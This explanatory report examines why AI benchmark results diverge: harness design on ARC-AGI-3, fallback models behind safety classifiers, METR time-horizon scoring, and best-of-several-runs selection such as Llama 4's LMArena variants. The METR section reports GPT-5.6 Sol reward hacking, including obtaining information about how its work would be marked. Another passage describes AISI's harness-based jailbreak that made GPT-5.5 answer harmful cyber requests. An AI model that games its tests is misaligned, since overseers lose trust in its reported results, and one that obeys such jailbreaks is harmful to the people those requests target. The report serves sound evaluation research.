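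OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a result from AISI's cyber ranges, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so AISI had found a lower bound on what the models could do. A developer or attacker using more tokens could have got further without contradicting AISI's results. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as performance under a stated harness and budget, not as the limit of a model's capability.

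A success rate on its own can also hide how practical an attack would be. Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token limit, so if a model succeeded in only 5% of such runs, each success would cost about $200, which many attackers could afford.

AISI's evidence comes only from cyber tasks, and the institute mentions results from METR suggesting that the gains may not extend to all software engineering. AISI also deliberately uses a small budget when it tracks how the length of the tasks that models can complete changes over time. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a time horizon, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. AISI has therefore published figures from budgets that differ by a factor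 of forty, each suited to the question being studied.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must experiment to work out what the controls do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need, and a model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with theirs.

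In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the model had done well at ordinary video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so on each turn Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

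OpenAI then tested Sol on the public games with two features of its service switched on. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on games it does not publish. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

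| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

These figures are much more informative than the pair for o3. A single evaluator produced all of them with one model and one set of games, so the differences within each row come from the harness and chance. Chance cannot explain much of differences this large, but it may explain smaller oddities, such as the higher score at no effort than at low effort in the Standard harness, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once and not to average. For the same reason, 99.9% is best read as the highest of six scores that were all about 98%.

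The effect of the harness also depends on the reasoning effort. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one point in the Provider Adapter, so a fixed correction could not convert one kind of score into the other. Astra scored 34 points higher at no reasoning effort with its memory intact than at maximum effort without its memory intact. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

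Astra's notes help explain how it reached 62.7% in the Standard harness. It invented a dense shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves should come next. A model that writes worse notes would presumably lose more when the harness discards its reasoning, so the Standard harness partly tests note-taking. That is a real ability, but a different one from learning an unfamiliar game with memory intact. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and believes that a future AGI should manage under the Standard harness's conditions.

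News reports compared scores from two different harnesses. They set the 99.9% that OpenAI's launch post gave for Astra beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, an improvement of 55 points over Sol. That is still a very large gain, but smaller than the 92 points suggested by the mismatched scores.

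The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* had already made a similar mistake in July, comparing Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives for Anthropic's model. The comparison doesn't show which model was better because the scores came from different harnesses and different games. OpenAI used the public set, while ARC Prize's verified scores come from its unpublished one. Even with the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard.

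ARC Prize also found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It called this a material milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The comparison with people holds only for the Provider Adapter harness.

### Claude Fable 5 and answers from another model

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. A small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which had the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. If a classifier flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, for example, Fable 5 did not answer it. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Through the API, the interface that most evaluators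 use, the request failed unless the evaluator had switched on this fallback.

Evaluators had to decide whether they were testing Fable 5 alone or together with its fallback model, Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how their decisions differed. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted the answers from Opus 4.8, which took over on about 8% of tasks in its main index, and ranked Fable 5 first with a score of 64.9. The testing company Vals AI calculated one set of scores with the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The evaluators behind the Agents' Last Exam benchmark separated the tasks Fable 5 did alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part. They had to search the logs to do this because their coding tool did not show the switch in its answers.

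ARC Prize did not test the model because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize does not let companies keep any of this data, so that its unpublished games stay private.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures, which moved the model from second place to 94th. Neither score is Fable 5's own accuracy. The gap between them means that answers involving Opus 4.8 were correct on 37.6% of the questions, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.4% by itself. Since it got 55.56% of the whole set right, its accuracy on the questions it answered alone was at least 89%. How well it would have answered the rest is unknown, because the classifiers mostly blocked particular subjects rather than a random sample of questions.

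The problem continued after that release. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench needed help from an older model in September. The score was 22.90% with that help and 10.69% if those tasks counted as failures. Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), while 32 of the 195 tasks with help succeeded (16%). The same test thus gave 11%, 23% or 42%, depending on whether the tasks with help were counted as failures, scored by their actual results, or left out. Even the 42% may be a poor guide to the model's ability on the whole benchmark, since the tasks that did not trigger a classifier may have been easier.

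Anthropic could avoid the problem in its own tests. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic says it sometimes tested Mythos 5 to measure the underlying ability and sometimes Fable 5 to measure what the public would get, and labelled each result. Most outsiders could check only the Fable 5 results, although METR and AISI had access before the release.

Anthropic said that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis recorded it in 8% of tasks. Both figures can be right, because benchmarks contain far more difficult science than ordinary conversations do.

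A model's safeguards could also change while its name stayed the same. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch and later brought it back with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on benchmarks that Mercor runs. The software engineering score dropped by about ten points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks about diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The model completed 243 of 480 tasks on a benchmark of professional office work, compared with 246 before. A safeguard can therefore lower one score sharply and leave another almost unchanged, even though neither test was meant to measure safeguards.

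### Matching the score to the claim

In its playbook, OpenAI divides evaluators' claims into three kinds and recommends a different setup for each. To claim that a model can do something, the evaluator should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have. To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness for all the models or a standard set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, the evaluator should mount the strongest attack that the expected kind of attacker could manage.

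The division resolves much of the confusion in these cases, but it leaves out something most readers care about, which is what they would get if they used the product. A strong setup may be beyond an ordinary user, and a controlled comparison may remove features that every user has. The Fable 5 scores with fallback describe the product well and the model badly. With this fourth question added, most of the disputed numbers have a proper use:

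| What someone wants to know | Suitable result |
|---|---|
| Could o3 solve a quarter of OpenAI's FrontierMath problems with heavy computing? | Over 25%, from OpenAI |
| How did o3 do in Epoch AI's usual setup? | About 10%, from Epoch AI |
| How well can Astra play unfamiliar games with its memory features on? | About 98%, Provider Adapter |
| How much did Astra improve on Sol under the same conditions? | 62.7% against 7.8%, Standard harness |
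| How well does Fable 5.1 with its fallback do on SRE Bench? | 22.9% |
| How often did Fable 5.1 succeed at the SRE Bench tasks it did alone? | 42% |

Claims about safeguards need the most care, because a better harness makes the developer's product look worse. AISI's experts found an attack that made GPT-5.5 answer every harmful cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that inserted the attack into each conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. A tester who only typed clever prompts might have reported that the safeguards held. OpenAI also warns that a test with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

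Fable 5's safeguards got mixed results of this kind at launch. Anthropic said outsiders competing for rewards had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. It also said AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. As with any failed attack, the number of hours spent is, on its own, weak evidence of how strong the safeguards were.

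### Standard or tailored harnesses

An evaluator who uses the same harness for every model can attribute differences in scores to the models, because no one can raise a weak model's score by building better software around it. ARC Prize had good reason to worry about this. The Decoder reported that in its tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-designed harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness had supplied much of the strategy, and it did not carry over to another game.

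The objection to a common harness is that it can favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation and sells them that way, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them under unusual conditions. The Decoder also suggested that ARC Prize may have connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's already had. If so, the July ranking partly reflected the interface. OpenAI's complaint was self-interested, but its experiment supports the complaint, and ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an even larger effect.

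The same objection applies to OpenAI's advice. In its playbook, OpenAI suggests Codex as a fixed harness for comparing coding agents from different companies, yet it says it trains its models to work the way Codex does. Other companies' models might be at the same disadvantage as Sol was on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run OpenAI's models in Codex as a minimum. This should bring their scores closer to the company's but make them less independent, because a fault in Codex would then affect both sides.

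François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed a sensible rule after OpenAI published its July result. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general features that every customer can use. This rule excludes the hand-designed harness for Opus 4.6 but permits the Provider Adapter, since retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games. Chollet conceded that the comparison may not be quite fair because companies offer different features, but he accepted this as long as evaluators report the settings and the cost.

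A standard harness is still better for ranking models or following progress over time, provided the evaluator updates it and retests older models, as METR did when it moved its time-horizon tests to new software. A tailored harness matters more for judging whether a model is dangerous, because an attacker will use whatever works. A poor setup could produce a score that is too low and lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

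ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of result from now on. Few evaluators could afford to do the same across many benchmarks. The twelve Astra runs cost about $359,000 at list prices, and they tested only one model on one set of games, varying only the harness and the reasoning effort.

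## When the result depends on what counts as success

Two evaluators can test the same configuration and publish different results if they mark the model's work by different rules. One evaluator can even get several results from a single set of logs. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and the model cheated on some of them. METR calculated a time horizon of 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts where the model cheated.

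### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since January 2026 METR has used version 1.1 of the test, which applies the same method to a larger set of 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A time horizon measures human working time, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people.

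METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or the times recorded during its quality checks.

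METR then runs the model six times on each task, and a program marks the results. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the marks.

The next step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, this is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time in hours, the curve can be written as:

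success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log₂ t − a))

The number a determines how well the model does on one-hour tasks, and b determines how fast its success rate falls each time the tasks double in length. The success rate is 50% where the exponent is zero, which happens when log₂ t = a/b. Therefore:

50% time horizon = 2^(a/b) hours

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

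METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its own data, refits the curve to each one, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes and the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors at METR (2026) wrote that they had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval allows for the choice of tasks but not for disputes over how they were marked, because every sample uses the same marks.

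### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR says a model cheats when it gets a better result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out, which other evaluators call reward hacking. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about how its work would be marked. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

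Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those four attempts, and 70% if they count as successes. METR applied the same three rules to Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the ten-attempt example | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
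|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | 70% | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that is more than two and a half years of AI progress. The interval for the standard rule is wide, but it includes neither of the other two estimates. If OpenAI had published the highest figure and METR the lowest, readers would have seen a very large gap between the developer's result and the independent evaluator's, even though both had used the same runs.

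The marks can change the time horizon so much partly because of the shape of the curve. As an illustration, a curve with a = 2.1 and b = 0.6 gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, and one with a = 3.24 and b = 0.4 gives 274 hours. The model succeeds at 43% of 16-hour tasks on the first curve and 84% on the second. That success rate only about doubles, but the second curve falls so slowly that it doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the length of the tasks in the test, so the 274 hours are an extrapolation.

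METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, because they depended too heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Leaving out the cheating also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five and a half years of full-time work. The estimate of over 270 hours was far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

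METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The judgement may well be right, but the trend is weak evidence about any one model, and an evaluator who expects every model to follow it would be slow to notice one that did not.

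Cheating had affected an earlier result, though much less. According to OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators, GPT-5.4's success rate first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking. OpenAI advises evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. METR gave all three estimates for Sol, which let readers see how much the decision mattered.

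### Is one scoring rule simply right?

There is a good case for METR's standard rule. METR's tasks set out what the model may do, and a model that breaks those conditions has not completed the task. Applying the rule to every model also keeps METR's results comparable over time.

Counting cheating as success is the worst of the three rules for measuring a time horizon, partly because METR timed people who were doing the work as intended. If a model cheats on a 20-hour task by finding the expected answer, it has not shown that it can do 20 hours of human work, because a person might have found the same answer in ten minutes. The 270-hour figure may reflect Sol's skill at exploiting weak tests, but hours of human work are the wrong unit for that skill.

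Counting cheating as failure may understate what a model can do, just as a student who gets a zero for copying might have been able to solve the problem. In the ten-attempt example, the model might have solved anywhere from none to all four of the disputed tasks if it had worked honestly, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The logs don't narrow this range because they contain no honest attempts at those tasks.

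Dropping the disputed attempts assumes that the model would have done equally well, on average, on the tasks where it cheated and the tasks where it didn't. That is doubtful if models cheat more when they are stuck, because the remaining attempts would then be on easier tasks and the result would be too high.

If METR had caught all the cheating, 11.3 hours would be a cautious lower estimate of what Sol could do without cheating. Any cheating it missed still counts as success and raises the estimate. What counts as cheating also depends partly on wording, and METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could both count every cheating attempt as a failure and still get different time horizons because one stated the rules more clearly.

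The best way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants finished work should count it as failure, because work that only appears to pass is useless and may be harmful. Someone who wants to know the most that a model could do has to consider that it might have been able to complete the disputed tasks honestly. Most of the disputed scores in the previous section had a proper use once readers knew the settings behind them, but here even complete disclosure would not show whether the model could have succeeded without cheating.

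New runs could provide one if METR closed the loopholes, made the instructions clearer and let the model try again. METR already repairs faulty tasks, and a full time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. However, a model that cheats often might find new loopholes, and the repaired tasks would differ slightly from the ones earlier models faced.

Even when a model hasn't cheated, its success can be disputed, because it can pass the tests and still fail by the standard that matters to a user. METR's programs check whether the work passes specific tests, but an employer would also care whether it was clear, complete and easy to maintain. In follow-up research, METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged the whole of their work instead of relying on automatic marking.

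*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every measure of AI capability captures something related to capability but not identical with it, and that no existing scale has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, no scoring rule could give a model's "true" capability as a single number, but some rules are still better than others. For example, counting cheating as success is a poor way to measure hours of human work.

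### Different analysts with the same data

Social scientists have studied this kind of disagreement by giving the same data to many research teams. The best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018), asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams chose their own statistical methods. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

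The results in that study varied because the teams made different defensible decisions, such as which other facts about the players to take into account. Each team's margin of error did not include the uncertainty from that choice. METR's intervals for Sol have the same weakness, since each applies to only one treatment of cheating.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the football data and argued that the main problem was an unclear question, which the teams had interpreted differently. The results varied much less once the question was precise. That criticism applies to part of the Sol case. "How often does the model pass without breaking the rules?" and "How often does it pass by any means?" have different answers. But a precise question about what Sol could have done honestly would not have removed the uncertainty, because the football teams had the data they needed, while METR lacked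 the runs to answer that question.

Individual analysts have worked on METR's data, though nobody has given it to dozens of teams. METR's calculation treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the models' intervals by 14%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would matter far more, because it could multiply or divide every time horizon by 2.3. An estimate of 11.3 hours could then become anything from about 5 to 26 hours, even if everyone agreed on which runs were successful.

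METR's treatment of failed human attempts also matters. If someone gives up after five hours, the task probably takes longer than five hours, but METR leaves that attempt out of its average. ErnestScribbler found that taking such failures into account raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because, according to its note on the method's limits, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The note also calculates that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would increase the average human times by about 25%.

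The trend is much more stable than the individual estimates. The doubling time of time horizons changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. If an error makes every task look twice as long as it is, every model's time horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. Errors that affect only long tasks can distort the trend more. For example, if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and recent models would seem less capable relative to older ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

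Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the shape of METR's curve. METR assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian let the curve bend and fitted it to results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's did, which is a good reason to prefer them, though many disputes about analysis have no such test to settle them.

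Human time may be an even worse guide to difficulty on other kinds of work. Using the same method, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. OpenAI found no relationship between the price of freelance programming jobs and how often a model completed them, although better-paid jobs should usually take longer. METR's note could not explain that result.

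### When the tasks become too easy

A test also stops giving useful numbers when it has too few tasks that the model cannot do. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to this point in early 2026, when its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) of METR advises against taking the figure literally, because there are far fewer very long tasks than short ones and the human completion times for the long ones are more often guesses.

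METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could establish only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first*. When METR published the result in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

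Five tasks give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. Six runs on each make thirty runs, but repeating the same tasks does not reduce question error. If the model succeeds half the time overall and its results follow the pattern Wang found on other benchmarks, the standard error of its success rate on the five tasks is about 17 points. A measured 50% would then be compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 83%. Even a hundred runs on each task would lower the standard error only to about 16 points.

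The upper end of Mythos Preview's interval does not establish a limit on the model. To find a limit, METR would need tasks that the model usually fails, and it had very few. If a model solved every task in the suite, the data would be consistent with any time horizon longer than the longest task.

METR could not find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 in June because of the same shortage of hard tasks. The model generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR concluded it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

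METR did find weaknesses, though it didn't express them as a number of hours. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. Based on these observations, the general trend and a little information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

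Harder tasks are expensive to make because METR has to pay people to do them. Timing three people on a task that takes a working month would use about 500 hours of skilled labour, and some of them would probably fail. Long projects also tend to involve other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. Evaluators would have to decide how much help a manager or colleague may give before they could say what a three-year time horizon means. Two evaluators could reasonably decide differently and get different results.

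By autumn METR was using other kinds of tests for Anthropic's newest models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic but also ran a few tests of its own. One measured the ability to carry out open-ended research and write a report. Another was a contest, under a limited budget, to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In November, METR published its judgement that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those whose results are easy to check. It based this mainly on a strong result in the training contest and on what Anthropic had told it.

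### Work that needs judgement

METR published an update on the capabilities of public models on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that were more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding.

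In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Longer software tasks would let the old test measure more capable models, but they would not make work like this easier to score. No program can check whether a proposed evaluation is worth running, so the result depends on the researchers' opinion.

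Whether models appear to succeed at the design task can depend heavily on where researchers set the standard. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article reports that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar was lower than usefulness. Depending on which finding it used, a headline could suggest that models cannot do the job at all or that they are progressing rapidly towards doing it.

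OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and more verifiable. People disagree about whether the real tasks need judgement that the models lack or are simply harder. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

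## How incentives affect what each side reports

Evaluators choose the setup, the scoring rule and which results to publish, and they often gain more from one outcome than from another. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that high benchmark scores help a developer win customers and sometimes recruit engineers and researchers. Independent evaluators have interests too, such as keeping their access to new models.

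A developer has an incentive to make its model look good, and the ways of doing so differ greatly in honesty. It can report false results, by publishing a number that no test produced or presenting one model's score as another's. It can test a model several times, or test several versions of it, and publish the best true result. It can also leave out the benchmarks on which the model does badly.

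An outsider who repeats a developer's published test can detect some of these practices more easily than others. If the developer reported a false score, the outsider's score may differ from it by any amount. If the developer chose which of several results on the same test to publish, the difference is usually small. If it chose which tests to publish, there is no difference, because every published score is accurate.

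### The best of several runs

Suppose each run of a benchmark gives a score that differs from the model's true score only by chance, in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. If F(x) is the probability that one run scores below x, then:

probability that the best of N runs scores below x = F(x)^N

A single run has an even chance of falling below the true score. All five of five runs do so only one time in 32, so the best of five is almost always too high. On average it is too high by:

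average overstatement = e(N) × σ

Here σ is the run-to-run noise, and e(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of runs | e(N) | Average overstatement with 2 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |

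Most of the benefit comes from the first few runs. The best of five also varies less than a single run, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points instead of 2, so a developer that repeated all five runs would probably get a similar best score and might take that as confirmation.

A team can also choose among results without intending to mislead, if it suspects a bug whenever a score looks low and reruns the test until the score looks right. With the 1.8 points of run error estimated earlier for a model at 85% on GPQA Diamond, publishing the better of just two runs would add 1.0 point on average. That is close to the 1.1 points by which developers' scores exceeded Epoch AI's, but it does not show that any developer did this.

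To avoid an inflated score, a developer can simply publish the average of all its runs, or use one batch of runs to choose its settings and a new batch to produce the score.

### Llama 4 and the private versions

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena that a different version of the model had earned. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta disclosed in fine print that it had entered an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation.

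LMArena then ranked the released version. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who had to scroll down to 32nd place to find it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its policies.

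Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions, calling it "simply not true". He attributed the uneven quality users saw to software that still needed to be stabilised. In his denial, he did not dispute that Meta had entered a special version on LMArena.

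Months later Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, The Decoder's report on the interview, adds that LeCun had recently claimed he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was senior enough to hear what had happened but may not have seen it directly, and he was leaving Meta after disagreements with the company.

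If LeCun is right, Meta's published results came from different versions of the model, and no single version achieved them all. For example, one version might score 80% on conversation and 60% on mathematics, while another scores 60% and 80%. A developer that publishes 80% for both has measured each number correctly, but no customer can use a model that achieves both. Combining results this way is worse than choosing among results for one model, but not as bad as inventing a score. Meta did disclose the special version on LMArena, though not prominently, and The Verge notes that Meta broke no explicit rule. The problem also didn't affect every benchmark, since Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Maverick was within three points of Epoch AI's.

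In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed data from about two million LMArena comparisons and found that LMArena let a few companies test many versions of their models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

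Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one small model to show how much this practice could benefit from luck. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% margin of roughly 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so chance could easily produce a 17-point difference. If a company entered 27 identical copies with the same margins, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average.

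Meta's versions presumably differed, so part of any gain would have been real. Let τ be the standard deviation of the versions' true scores and σ the noise in each measurement. The best measured score is then higher than the average version's by e(N) × √(τ² + σ²). A share of that advantage, σ²/(τ² + σ²), comes from luck:

average overstatement = e(N) × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

If a company tests five versions and τ and σ are both 2 points, the winner scores 3.3 points above the average version. Half of that lead is real, and half is luck that would disappear if the company tested the winner again. Even the real half may only mean that the winner is better at pleasing LMArena's voters. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% LMArena data, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

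Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta gained. They also have an interest of their own, since most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The study began after they noticed that LMArena was showing Cohere's model to voters less often than rivals' models. They disclosed this, and the result with identical copies does not depend on their motives. They recommend that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company may test at once.

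### OpenAI's edits to the Astra announcement

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, in a blog post whose numbers changed several times within about a day. Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, reconstructed the changes from copies in an internet archive.

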